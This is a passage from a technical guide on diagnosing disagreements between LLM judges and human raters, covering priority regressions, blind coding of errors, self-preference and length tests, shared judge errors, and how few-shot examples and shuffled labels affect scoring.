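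To estimate priorities, the researchers fitted a logistic regression for each judge:

$$P(\text{judge prefers A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87})}}$$

Each $d$ records which answer has more of a quality, and each weight $w$ shows how strongly that quality predicts the judge's choice. The constant $b$ captures any general preference for the answer labelled A. Weights estimated from separate halves of one judge's data were very similar, with a reliability of at least 0.91. Weights from different judges were less similar, with an average correlation of 0.61, or 0.58 when every judge's weights came from the same set of quality comparisons. For Gemma 3 27B, empathy had a larger weight than correctness. The weights describe patterns in a judge's choices and don't show how the model computes them.

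Replacing these weights with ones fitted to each dataset's reference labels, most of which are human preferences, raised average agreement from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. This suggests that wrong priorities account for part of the disagreement. Some of the gain may also come from lower noise, because the new verdict combines 87 separate comparisons, each made in both orders, and is therefore less noisy than a single overall choice.

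A judge can follow its rubric and still have different priorities from human raters. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that many rubrics list criteria without specifying what to do when they conflict. If one answer is safer and another is more concise, either can win under such a rubric. The judge and the human raters each have to decide which criterion matters more, and the judge usually doesn't state its decision. Removing or rewording the criteria won't reveal this cause of disagreement, because the rubric never included a priority to test.

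In direct assessment, an evaluator can look for the same problem by having the judge score each criterion as well as the whole text, then fitting an ordinary regression of the overall score on the criterion scores. Fitting the same regression to the human ratings shows where the judge's priorities differ from the raters'. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "schematic adherence" for the share of variation in the overall scores that the regression explains, and cites values from 0.10 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. A low value could mean that the judge relies on unstated criteria, but random variation in the overall scores would also lower it, so the evaluator should average scores over several runs before fitting the regression.

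The regression works only if the criterion scores measure different things. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) tested this in 25 models with no instruction training by adjusting the internal activity associated with one essay criterion at a time. For all four criteria that the design could measure reliably, the adjustment changed the score generally instead of affecting that criterion separately. The human ratings may partly explain this, because people who like an essay tend to score it highly on everything. Whatever the cause, when all of a judge's criterion scores rise and fall together, a regression can't show which criterion the judge is using.

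## Reading and classifying individual disagreements

Statistics can show that a judge ranks texts differently from people, or that it barely responds to its rubric, but someone has to read an answer to find out why the judge gave it a 5 when people gave it a 2.

Anyone who reads thirty disagreements with a theory in mind will find a few that fit it. The evaluator therefore needs a fair sample and a second reader. Once a cause looks likely, the evaluator also needs an experiment that changes only that cause.

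### Choosing and coding the cases

The evaluator should rescale the judge's scores before sampling disagreements to read. Otherwise, if the judge is generally lenient, the sample would consist mostly of texts it scored a point too high for the same reason. After rescaling, the evaluator can sort the disagreements by size and direction and draw, say, 30 from each group, so that the sample includes enough of the rare large errors.

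Sampling equal numbers of texts from groups of different sizes distorts the totals, so the results need to be weighted by group size. Suppose the judge scored 50 texts far too high and 250 slightly too high. Readers check 30 texts from each group and find an overlooked factual error in 18 from the first and 6 from the second. These errors appear in 40% of the sample, but the weighted estimate is 60% of 50 plus 20% of 250, which is 80 of the 300 disagreements, or 27%.

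The sample should also include answers that the judge and the human raters scored alike. If half the overrated answers sound very confident, that means little until we know how many of the answers with matching scores do too. Including these answers also keeps people reading the sample from assuming that somebody made a mistake on every one.

Two people should then separately read what the judge read, score each text and mark any errors in it. They see the two existing scores only after this, in random order and without knowing which is the judge's, and choose a code for the disagreement. Marking the exact words where an error occurs, as people did for *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors, makes it easier to tell an overlooked error from a general difference of opinion.

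The blind first step guards against anchoring. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026), four people rated how appropriate GPT-5-mini's verdicts were on 250 answers about images. The paper attributes most of the low-agreement cases to superficial keyword matching or excessive leniency. These explanations are useful leads, but the raters could see the verdicts, so anchoring may have affected their ratings.

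Six codes cover the causes that recur in published error analyses, and each suggests an experiment:

| Code | What the reader finds | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The right score depends on a fact the judge seems not to know | Supply the fact or a reference answer |
| Missed error | The text contains a mistake that the judge had the means to find | Correct the mistake and see whether the score rises |
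| Strictness about wording | An acceptable answer uses different words or adds harmless detail | Reword it to match the reference |
| Credit for surface features | Length, tone or keywords seem to have raised the score | Remove the feature and keep the content |
| Ambiguous rubric | Both scores follow from reasonable readings of the rubric | Add the missing rule |
| Faulty human label | The human score looks wrong on rereading | Collect new blind ratings |

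Some codes need a rule to separate them. For example, a wrong date in a summary is a missed error if the article gives the right date, and a case of missing knowledge if it doesn't. When several codes fit, readers can record them all and mark the one that best explains the disagreement. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), which automates this kind of error analysis, instead had its human annotators skip cases with several problems, an apparently wrong label, or content beyond their expertise. Skipping these cases makes sense when testing an automatic coder, but when diagnosing disagreements, skipping doubtful labels would hide labeling errors as a possible cause.

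Readers often disagree about how to classify an answer even when they agree on its score. For *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), native speakers in dozens of communities wrote riddles about their own cultures, scored AI models' answers from 0 to 3, and sorted the answers into 13 types. On about 4,000 answers with two sets of labels, kappa was 0.80 for whether the answer was correct but only 0.41 for its type, even though different types within the same score counted as partial agreement.

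The same mistake can reasonably be coded in two ways. One German riddle asks for the "name of the German 9/11", meaning *Schicksalstag*, the "day of fate" on 9 November. Two of the models' answers named the American attacks of 11 September 2001. One was coded as the right category but the wrong entity, and the other as "other", with a note that the model had misread the date format.

A short list of codes with written rules should do better than 13 loosely defined ones. The two readers can code 20 cases together, merge any codes they keep confusing, and code the rest separately. They should report their kappa next to the counts. The counts will have sampling error even if the readers never disagree. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen cases get a code, the true share could easily be anywhere from 12% to 28%.

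### Two judges with opposite errors

Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues (2026), in *RUMBA*, tested how well AI systems remember long conversations. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer and chose one of four labels: wrong, incomplete, correct, or correct with unsupported extra detail. The last two counted as correct. POLLUX, a judge model trained for Russian, graded the Russian version, and DeepSeek-R1 graded an English translation. A linguist then sorted the cases in which a judge's label differed from the human one:

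| Type of error | POLLUX | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answer counted as incorrect | 37 | 11 |
| Unacceptable answer counted as correct | 21 | 36 |
| Wrong label, but no effect on correct or incorrect | 19 | 49 |
| Total | 77 | 96 |

The totals are only 5.0% and 6.2% of the benchmark's 1,543 questions, but the types of error suggest different fixes. POLLUX mostly rejected answers it should have accepted, often by calling a correct answer incomplete. DeepSeek-R1 mostly accepted answers it should have rejected, and it labelled 21 plainly wrong answers as correct. Telling the judge to be stricter might help DeepSeek-R1 but would probably make POLLUX worse. However, the two judges worked in different languages, so the difference may come partly from the language or the translation.

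The label numbers can also give the wrong direction for a disagreement. On the scale from 0 to 3, "correct with unsupported detail" is one point above "correct", although it is a criticism. DeepSeek-R1 gave this label to 16 answers that were simply correct, and sorting by the numbers alone would wrongly count these cases as generous scoring.

Shevtsova and colleagues attribute 50 of POLLUX's errors and 87 of DeepSeek-R1's to misjudging the key meaning of the answer. Both judges had the reference answer, so not knowing the right answer can't be the main explanation. But this category is too broad to help fix the errors, because a judge that accepts a wrong answer has misjudged its meaning almost by definition. More useful categories would be based on what the judge got wrong, such as a date, a negation or the person an answer refers to.

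### Rejecting good answers

GPT-4o was much too strict as a judge of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected real questions about South Korean fire-safety rules, along with the National Fire Agency's official replies. GPT-4o answered the questions and then judged its own answers against the official ones. Two of the researchers also rated the answers independently, with a kappa of 0.88 between them.

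The judge agreed with the human raters on 88.3% of answers. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers, which was 15% of those that people accepted, and wrongly accepted 0.9%, which was 3% of those that people rejected. If the judge, GPT-4o, favoured its own answers, the effect was too weak to make it more lenient than the human raters.

Chae and colleagues give two different accounts of the wrong rejections. In one place they describe answers that were factually consistent but less specific than the judge required. In their qualitative analysis, they say most rejections happened when the official reply was short and the answer contained more detail. They don't count either kind. Both could follow from the prompt's instruction to accept answers that were correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer". That phrase doesn't specify how much is sufficient or how to treat extra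 detail, so some of these cases probably belong under "ambiguous rubric". Rerunning the judge without the phrase would test whether it contributed to the rejections.

The riddle study found a similar problem with valid alternatives. Its two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, agreed with native speakers about as well as native speakers agreed with one another. But each judge rejected 25 to 29% of the answers that people had coded as valid but different from the reference, such as another accepted name for the same game. They rejected only about 5% of the answers coded simply as correct. The judges may have lacked information about the alternative names, or they may have had it and still required the reference answer. Stating in the prompt that the two names refer to the same game would distinguish these explanations.

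Nguyen and colleagues also report that the judges were lenient towards the strongest models. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. A strong model's wrong answers may be more plausible, but faulty human labels could produce the same pattern. Suppose people mistakenly reject 2% of correct answers. About 7% of the rejected answers would then be correct for a model that is right 80% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a model that is right 10% of the time. A perfect judge would accept these answers and appear lenient towards the stronger model. Asking a second native speaker to rescore the answers that both judges accepted would show how much of the leniency is real.

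### Missing knowledge and reference answers

Knowledge should matter most in expert fields. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose between pairs of answers to 25 questions in each field. The experts agreed with LLM judges 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

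Those results are two years old and come from pairwise comparison. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current judges. The closest newer evidence is the 2026 study of chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis, in which the judge's agreement with people depended heavily on the criterion. Neither study shows that missing knowledge caused the disagreements. Psychologists might disagree with the judge because they know more, or because they care more about how an answer treats a distressed person.

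Supplying a reference answer can help separate these explanations. The evaluator has the judge score the same texts with and without the reference, then counts how many errors disappear. If the judge overrates a dangerous diet plan until it is given the correct advice, it probably lacked the knowledge. If it still overrates the plan, it may be failing to apply the advice or giving safety too little weight.

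The evaluator should also count new errors, because a reference can make a judge reject valid alternatives. A further run with a deliberately wrong reference can test whether the judge is only comparing texts. If it accepts whatever matches the wrong reference, its improvement with the right one doesn't show that it can recognise a good answer.

### Changing one feature at a time

To test whether a surface feature affects scores, the evaluator makes a second version of each text that differs only in that feature. The judge scores both versions several times, to average out random variation. People should score both as well, since they may also like longer or more polished answers. The difference to explain is

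$$(\bar{J}_{\text{edited}} - \bar{J}_{\text{original}}) - (\bar{H}_{\text{edited}} - \bar{H}_{\text{original}})$$

where $\bar{J}$ and $\bar{H}$ are the average scores from the judge and from people. If a longer version gains 0.5 points from the judge and 0.1 from people, length accounts for 0.4 points of disagreement on those texts.

It is hard to edit an answer so that only one thing changes. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) uses seven kinds of edit. Four of them only add a note, for example about an answer's prestige or popularity, and leave the answer unchanged, so any change in the score must come from the note. Edits to length and emotional tone have to alter the prose and might accidentally make it worse, so graduate students checked 250 edited answers of each kind for lost quality.

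Making texts the same length is a weak test of whether judges favour length itself. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges preferred the longer of two summaries in about 74% of the pairs they decided. The researchers then had the summarising models rewrite their summaries to a common length. The figure fell to about 57%, but the winning summaries were now only about one word longer on average, so there was almost no difference in length to favour. We would expect this drop if judges favour length, but also if they favour content and longer summaries contain more of it.

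*Judging the Judges* (2026) avoids this problem by lengthening 50 answers without adding any facts. Three judges still tended to prefer the longer version. The same judges chose a complete answer over a shortened one 88 to 100% of the time, so they also recognised real content.

These were pairwise tests, and the effect on single scores could be much smaller. A very slight preference for length can decide which of two answers wins, but might never be strong enough to turn a 4 into a 5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

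*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) had six judges answer yes-or-no questions about single chatbot replies, many of which gave advice in regulated fields such as finance. The researchers translated the replies from English into five other languages, which should not affect their safety. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on whether the advice was safe matched across languages 80% of the time, with an alpha of 0.58. Gemini 2.5 Flash's matched 87% of the time, with an alpha of 0.46. GPT-4o mini's matched every time, but only because it gave every reply the same verdict.

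The study also tested ten rewrites of each English advice reply, such as more formal, shorter, or longer versions. Safety verdicts again matched very often, but the alphas were much lower. These results show that changes in language and style can change a judge's verdicts. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show whether those changes make the judge disagree with people more.

### Testing for self-preference

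A judge may overrate answers from its own model. A higher average score for its own answers isn't enough to show this, because those answers may be better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored its own work an average of 1.09 points higher than other models' work. The gap was 0.86 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.51 points for Claude Opus 4.7, while Grok 4.3 scored its own work 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

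Two of the ten judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, showed almost no difference. They also gave at least 81% of their ratings on every quality to two neighbouring scores. Because they used so little of the scale, their ratings could hardly have shown a preference even if they had one, so they may only look unbiased.

Human ratings allow a fairer comparison. Suppose a judge gives its own answers 4.5 on average and another model's answers 4.0, while people give them 4.3 and 3.9. The judge's gap is 0.5 points and the human gap is 0.4, so only the 0.1-point difference between the gaps needs explaining.

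Even that may not be self-preference, because a judge that can't solve a question will also have trouble recognising anyone else's mistakes on it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for those of a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

Changing the stated author is a cleaner experiment because the text stays the same. The evaluator can label one answer as the judge's own work, then as another model's, then as a person's. This measures only the effect of the label, and a judge could ignore labels but still favour its own style of writing.

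### Why the judge's explanation isn't enough

Most judges can explain their scores, but an explanation that comes after the score can't have influenced it. Such explanations are therefore no substitute for coding the cases. The English prompt in *RUMBA* asked for the verdict first and a short explanation second. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it replies, but the explanation in its reply still follows the verdict.

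A judge's score may not follow from its reasons, even when the reasons come first. In 21 of POLLUX's 77 errors, the reasoning was mostly plausible but the verdict contradicted it, so a coder who read only the reasoning would have missed the error. An explanation can also leave out what actually influenced the score. If a judge gives an answer a 5 because it is long, the explanation is more likely to mention thoroughness than length.

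Explanations are still a good source of ideas to test. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study as unsafe, on the stated grounds that an LLM shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. If that was the actual reason, the same advice should pass when the prompt attributes it to a qualified adviser. Likewise, if a judge's explanation for a score of 3 is that the answer lacks a date, the evaluator can add the date and have the judge score the answer again.

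### Errors that several judges share

When several LLM judges give a text the same score and human raters give it a different one, the human label may be wrong. The judges' agreement is weaker evidence of this if they often make the same mistakes.

Suppose three judges give yes-or-no verdicts, each is wrong on 15% of texts, and 3% of the human labels are wrong. If the judges' errors are independent, all three will rarely be wrong together, and about 85% of the labels they unanimously contradict will be wrong. If each judge is still wrong on 15% of texts but all three are wrong together on 8%, less than a quarter of the contradicted labels will be wrong.

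Real judges are closer to the second case. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales, 84 in all, and checked how GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored the same items. Of the 252 LLM verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

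Strict judges will often give the same wrong score even if they have nothing more specific in common. To account for this, Rao and Callison-Burch calculated how often each LLM gave that wrong score to other texts with the same criterion and human label. If the errors were independent, those rates would have produced 50.3% repeats. Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's kind, gave a similar result, with 86.5% repeats compared with an expected 47.9%. Because of such shared errors, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine is worth about two independent votes.

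The human labels were doubtful in many of these cases. Jev made 72 of its confident errors on the datasets with several raters, and the raters had disagreed among themselves on 62 of them. This count is hard to interpret without knowing how often the raters disagreed on texts that Jev scored correctly, which is another reason to code agreed cases as controls. The raters were unanimous on the other ten, so disagreement among them can't explain those errors.

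Some apparent errors came from how the researchers combined the human ratings. On a set of essays by English learners, nearly half of the average human scores fell exactly between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up. The Decider's scores were on average 0.46 levels below these rounded labels but only 0.23 below the unrounded averages, and the difference disappeared when the labels were rounded down. Anyone classifying such disagreements should see the separate ratings as well as the rounded label.

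Labels can also measure the wrong thing. On a set of long answers to everyday questions, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the labels 68.1% of the time, about as often as the judges did. A judge that disagrees with labels like these may not be wrong.

New blind ratings are the most direct way to settle the matter. The evaluator can give fresh raters a mixture of texts on which all the judges contradicted the label, texts on which only one did, and texts on which none did. If the new raters often side with the judges on the first group, the labels need correcting. If they confirm the old labels, the judges share a fault. (Disagreement between judges is informative in a different way. In the riddle study, native speakers disagreed about whether an answer was correct in 27% of the cases that split the two judges, and in only about 3% of the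 others.)

A shared fault can still have several causes. Rao and Callison-Burch list overly literal reading, similar training, reluctance to give top scores, and conventions that the human raters knew but the rubric left out. Their data can't separate these causes, but they propose a test in which untrained readers score with the judges' rubric. If those readers make the same errors as the judges, the rubric is probably missing something that the original raters knew. If they score like the original raters, the fault more likely comes from the judges' training.

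## Testing what examples in the prompt change

If the original raters knew conventions that the rubric leaves out, an evaluator can show the judge some of the texts they scored, much as exam boards do when training new markers. But adding examples changes several things about a prompt at once, and some of these changes can raise or lower agreement with people without teaching the judge anything about quality. If agreement rises, the evaluator still has to find out which change caused it.

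### What a demonstration can convey

Suppose the coherence prompt from the first section also contained a news article, a summary of it and the line "Score: 2". This example and a few more like it could convey four things:

- the format of the reply, here a single digit after the word "Score";
- the set of labels, meaning which scores people actually use;
- the kind of text to expect, such as short, machine-written summaries;
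- the link from text to score, meaning how disorganised a summary has to be before people give it a 2.

Only the link between answers and scores in the examples conveys the raters' standards. The judge could learn everything else the examples show even if the scores were wrong. Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that models can do well even when the labels in the examples are wrong. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) found the same on two sentiment tasks with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Accuracy was about 0.90 on one task and 0.74 on the other, whether the examples had true labels, the model's own guesses or random labels. The model could presumably recognise a favourable review without examples.

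Wrong labels matter more when the model can't infer the answer from the format. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels in the examples given to two models that take audio input. The models followed the requested format as well as before, but their speech transcriptions got worse.

Models can also learn from examples to use a category name in a way that contradicts what they would otherwise assume. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B sort political texts, such as reports of violence in Pakistan, into categories defined in the prompt. In one experiment, they attached every definition to the name of a different category. When the examples kept their original labels, Mistral almost never followed the new definitions (its F1 score against them was about 0.02). When the examples' labels matched the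 new definitions, its F1 was between 0.49 and 0.70 across three datasets.

Mishra and colleagues also kept the original definitions and changed only the labels in the examples. This lowered F1 for both models on all three datasets, by 0.03 to 0.38. The written definitions offset the wrong labels only partly, if at all. If quality judges behave the same way, a judge may still apply the old standard when an evaluator revises the rubric but leaves old scores in the examples.

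### Copying the commonest or latest score

Examples in the prompt can distort a model's answers in two well-known ways. The model tends to favor the label that most of the examples have (majority-label bias) and the label of the last example (recency bias). In 2021, Zhao and colleagues studied such effects in GPT-3. They estimated the model's bias by giving it an input with no content, so that any preference for a label had to come from the prompt or the model itself, and then corrected its other answers to offset that bias.

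Yoshida (2024), in *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-Shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, found both distortions in essay scores from GPT models. They were stronger in GPT-3.5 than in GPT-4, so they may be weaker still in current models, but they are easy to check for. With good examples, some versions of GPT-3.5 agreed more closely with human raters than some versions of GPT-4 did.

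Even one example can change the results. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested whether small models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Most did best when the one example in the prompt showed a sentence that does follow. On one dataset, though, the mix of labels that Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 gave was closest to the true mix when the prompt had no example.

A judge might also treat the mix of scores in the examples as a sign of how common each score is, so a balanced set of correct examples could mislead it. Suppose nine summaries in ten deserve a 5 for consistency and the rest deserve a 4, and the judge finds a possible flaw that is three times as likely in a summary that deserves a 4. The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of a 5 and the flaw reduces them to 3 to 1, so the judge should still give a 5. But if the prompt contains one example of each score and the judge treats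 the two scores as equally common, the odds start even and the flaw moves them to 3 to 1 in favour of a 4. The judge would then mark down many summaries that deserve a 5. It is not known whether LLMs combine evidence like this.

In *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025), Llama 4 sometimes scored all five abstracts in the prompt instead of only the target one, so an evaluator should read a few raw replies before interpreting any statistics.

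### Shuffling the scores and changing the order

To find out what the examples contribute, the evaluator can have the judge score the same texts under four conditions:

- with no examples;
- with examples and their correct human scores;
- with the same examples, but with the scores shuffled among them;
- with the correct examples in a different order.

The examples must come from outside the set of texts being scored. Shuffling the scores among the examples keeps the format, the texts and the number of times each score appears, and breaks only the link between text and score. If every example has a different score, a random shuffle leaves one score with its original text on average, however many examples there are. That is a larger share of the examples in a short prompt, where it is better to give every text a wrong score. The evaluator should try several shuffles and several orders of the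 examples, because any one may be unusual, and compare the differences with run-to-run noise.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Scores are the same under all four conditions | The judge isn't using the examples, or already scores as they suggest |
| Correct and shuffled examples help equally | The gain comes from the format, the labels or the kind of text |
| Correct examples help and shuffled ones don't | The judge is learning from the link between text and score |
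| Shuffled examples do harm and correct ones don't help | The judge uses the link, but the correct examples add nothing useful |
| Scores change with the order | Recency bias or another effect of position |

The evaluator should check the mean and spread of the judge's scores and their correlation with human scores separately. If correct examples lower a lenient judge's mean score but don't change the correlation, they have changed how the judge uses the scale but not how it ranks answers. Rescaling the scores would have the same effect with a shorter prompt.

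The gain in correlation from adding examples splits into two parts:

$$r_{\text{correct}} - r_{\text{none}} = (r_{\text{shuffled}} - r_{\text{none}}) + (r_{\text{correct}} - r_{\text{shuffled}})$$

Suppose the judge's correlation with people is 0.50 without examples, 0.57 with examples whose scores are shuffled, and 0.58 with examples whose scores are correct. Of the 0.08 gain, 0.07 doesn't depend on the scores being right, so collecting more human ratings for the prompt would probably waste money. The split isn't exact, because a judge that follows shuffled scores will do worse, and the 0.07 can then understate how much the format and labels helped.

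A capable judge might also disregard shuffled scores because they make no sense. Reversing the scores, so that every 1 becomes a 5 and every 2 a 4, gives it a consistent rule to follow. If the judge followed the reversed examples completely, its correlation with human scores would turn negative. Mishra and colleagues' relabelling is closer to reversal than to random shuffling, which may be one reason their examples had such a large effect.

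The published experiments described here cover sentiment, sound and political categories. None shuffles human quality scores, so they leave open how much LLM judges learn from the link between each example answer and its score.

### One agreed example per label

Van den Burg and colleagues compared prompts with and without correct examples on their 29 tasks, with the same three models. For every label, they added one text on which the human raters had agreed. On average this did almost nothing, but the average conceals enormous changes in both directions:

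| Accuracy (%) without → with examples | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval fluency | 4.5 → 35.6 | 3.3 → 8.9 | 2.6 → 4.6 |
| SummEval consistency | 83.6 → 75.0 | 68.8 → 12.0 | 68.8 → 36.6 |
| SummEval coherence | 31.5 → 25.0 | 28.8 → 24.9 | 40.9 → 27.3 |
| SummEval relevance | 37.3 → 25.6 | 31.3 → 1.9 | 41.3 → 37.8 |
| Coherence of explanations (e-SNLI) | 84.7 → 83.7 | 39.4 → 86.3 | 73.6 → 77.8 |
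| Mean change over 29 tasks, in points | +0.8 | +1.14 | −1.4 |
| Standard deviation of the changes | 7.2 | 19.7 | 8.5 |

Accuracy rose in 44 of the 87 combinations of model and task and fell in 42. Claude's small average gain comes entirely from SummEval fluency. Without that task, its average change is −0.3 points.

Van den Burg and colleagues suggest that the longer prompts may have made the instructions harder to follow, or approached the limit of what the models could read. They didn't test this, and length can't be the whole explanation. The examples for the four SummEval qualities should be about equally long, since they come from the same articles and summaries, but in all three models accuracy rose on fluency and fell on the other three qualities.

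Another possible cause is that the prompt had the same number of examples for each score. This fits the results for consistency, where the experts gave mostly top scores but the examples included every score once. All three models got worse there, and Mixtral got much worse. It fits coherence less well, because the experts' scores were more spread out and accuracy still fell. It also wouldn't explain the gains on fluency. If the fluency prompt used a scale of 1 to 3, as suspected earlier, an example with a 5 would have shown the judges that higher scores were possible. The gains would then come from learning the labels, but this is only a guess, and Mixtral and Llama gained very little.

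A third possibility is that the texts everyone agreed on are too easy. Seeing one summary that all raters gave a 1 and another that they all gave a 5 does little to help a judge tell a 3 from a 4. This might explain why the examples helped so little, but not why they did so much harm.

Nobody has separated the effect of the mix of scores in the examples from the effect of the length they add to the prompt. One experiment would keep the number and length of the examples the same but choose them so that their scores occur in the proportions that people use. If accuracy on consistency recovered, that would point to the mix of scores as the cause. Another experiment would add the same amount of unscored text to the zero-shot prompt, and a fall in accuracy on consistency would point to length.

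Most of the changes disappeared when van den Burg and colleagues used their lookup table to convert judge labels to human ones. With examples in the prompt, the table raised Mixtral's accuracy on consistency from 12.0% to 83.1%, almost the same as the 84.4% it reached with the table and no examples. Averaged over all tasks, adding examples when the table was in use changed accuracy by only 0.3 points for Claude, 1.3 for Mixtral and 0.4 for Llama. The examples therefore seem to have mainly changed which labels the judges used and done little to help them tell texts apart, although the table can also hide changes in ranking.

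### More consistent scores without more agreement

Examples can make a judge more consistent without making it agree more with human raters. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues showed judges three sample comparisons, one in which answer A was better, one in which answer B was better and one tie. They measured how often a judge gave the same verdict when the two answers were swapped. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with human raters stayed about the same. The longer prompts also cost four times as much.

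With examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's consistency rose from 46.2% to 55.0%, but its position bias remained. Without examples, it favoured whichever answer came first in 50.0% of cases and whichever came second in 1.2%. With examples, it favoured the first in 16.2% and the second in 28.7%.

In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested direct assessment with far more examples. GPT-4o scored Llama 3 70B's answers to 200 school maths problems on a scale of 1 to 10. The prompt contained up to 128 other problems and answers in the main experiments, and up to 512 in further runs. These examples came with scores and explanations that GPT-4o had written earlier, without any examples in its prompt.

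GPT-4o gave the same score on two runs more often as the number of examples grew, but the improvement levelled off by 256 examples. Adding examples without scores had almost no effect on consistency. Song and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare explanations written with and without examples in the prompt. After they corrected for the order of the explanations, GPT-4o preferred the ones written with examples, and this preference grew with the number of examples.

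The study contains no human ratings, so it doesn't show that many examples bring a judge's scores closer to people's. The scores in the prompt were GPT-4o's own, so they couldn't convey anyone else's standards. If most of the examples had similar scores, majority-label bias alone could have made GPT-4o more consistent. The comparison of explanations shows which ones GPT-4o preferred, but doesn't directly test whether the scores were right.

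The maths problems have known answers, so Song and colleagues could have checked whether correct solutions got higher scores than incorrect ones. This would have shown whether the examples made the scores more accurate, but it would not have measured agreement with people. The result suggests that GPT-4o used the scores in its examples, so a prompt with a hundred human-scored texts might move its scores towards human ones. Evaluators need a many-shot experiment that tests this.

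### Supplying facts instead of scores

A prompt can also give the judge new information about the text. Alloula and colleagues tested this by adding a short explanation of a term or event in the request, not a scored example, to the prompts of the same 13 safety judges that had shown low steerability. They call the share of a judge's verdicts that change its context sensitivity.

One dataset, written for this purpose, contains 194 English requests that mention slang or events from after July 2024, close to the end of the judges' training data. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the average F1 score by 0.06. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. Explaining regional terms in the multilingual requests did not consistently help, probably because most of the judges already knew them. About 3% of the words in those requests were missing from a large sample of web text, compared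 with 25% in the requests with new slang.

Judges kept their verdicts on over 70% of the multilingual requests when they received extra information. Many of those verdicts were presumably right already, so this doesn't show that the judges ignored the information. More tellingly, verdicts changed about twice as often on the requests with new terms, and more often on requests with rarer words. When Alloula and colleagues gave the judges explanations from other requests, performance hardly dropped, so the judges weren't just reacting to having more text in the prompt.

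These results suggest that adding a fact to the prompt is likely to help if the coded disagreements show that the judge lacks it. Adding facts the judge already has probably won't change its scores. Alloula and colleagues also found no consistent correlation between context sensitivity and steerability, so a judge that is highly sensitive to context won't necessarily follow altered criteria.

### Choosing human-rated examples

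Results with human-rated examples range from large gains in agreement to small losses. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) summarizes earlier work on essay scoring, where example essays improve agreement substantially. When models scored the quality of journal articles, examples raised the correlation with human scores in 6 of 10 comparisons. But *CLIN* (2026), a study of creativity in short Persian literary texts, found that human-rated examples generally lowered the correlation. The scores of its best few-shot judge, GPT-4.1, hardly changed.

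A popular method is to choose examples that resemble the text being labeled. Mishra and colleagues retrieved the 8 to 20 most similar training texts for each new text, together with their human labels. This raised Mistral's F1 from 0.55 to 0.77 on texts about Pakistani political violence and from 0.40 to 0.55 on sentences from party manifestos, but by only 0.02 on reports of US protests. Choosing the most similar texts worked better than choosing some from every category, and random examples lowered F1 in every comparison.

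Much of this gain did not require an LLM. Mishra and colleagues also gave each text the most common label among its retrieved neighbours, and this vote recovered 93% of Mistral's gain on political violence and 75% on manifestos. The same check is useful when an evaluator retrieves examples for a judge, with the neighbours' average human score as the prediction. If that average matches human scores as well as the judge's scores do, the judge is adding little.

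Choosing examples that resemble the item being judged is probably less useful for quality scores than for topics. Two reports of bombings are likely to belong in the same category, but two summaries of one article can use nearly the same words and deserve very different scores. In *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025), which tested whether models could recognise lazy arguments in peer reviews, the researchers settled on one fixed, randomly chosen example. Examples still raised accuracy on the easier version of the task by about 20 points for two models. For judging whether documents answer a search query, however, *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites a comparison of seven selection methods that favoured many examples from the same query. Because these examples share the query, they help show what counts as an answer to it.

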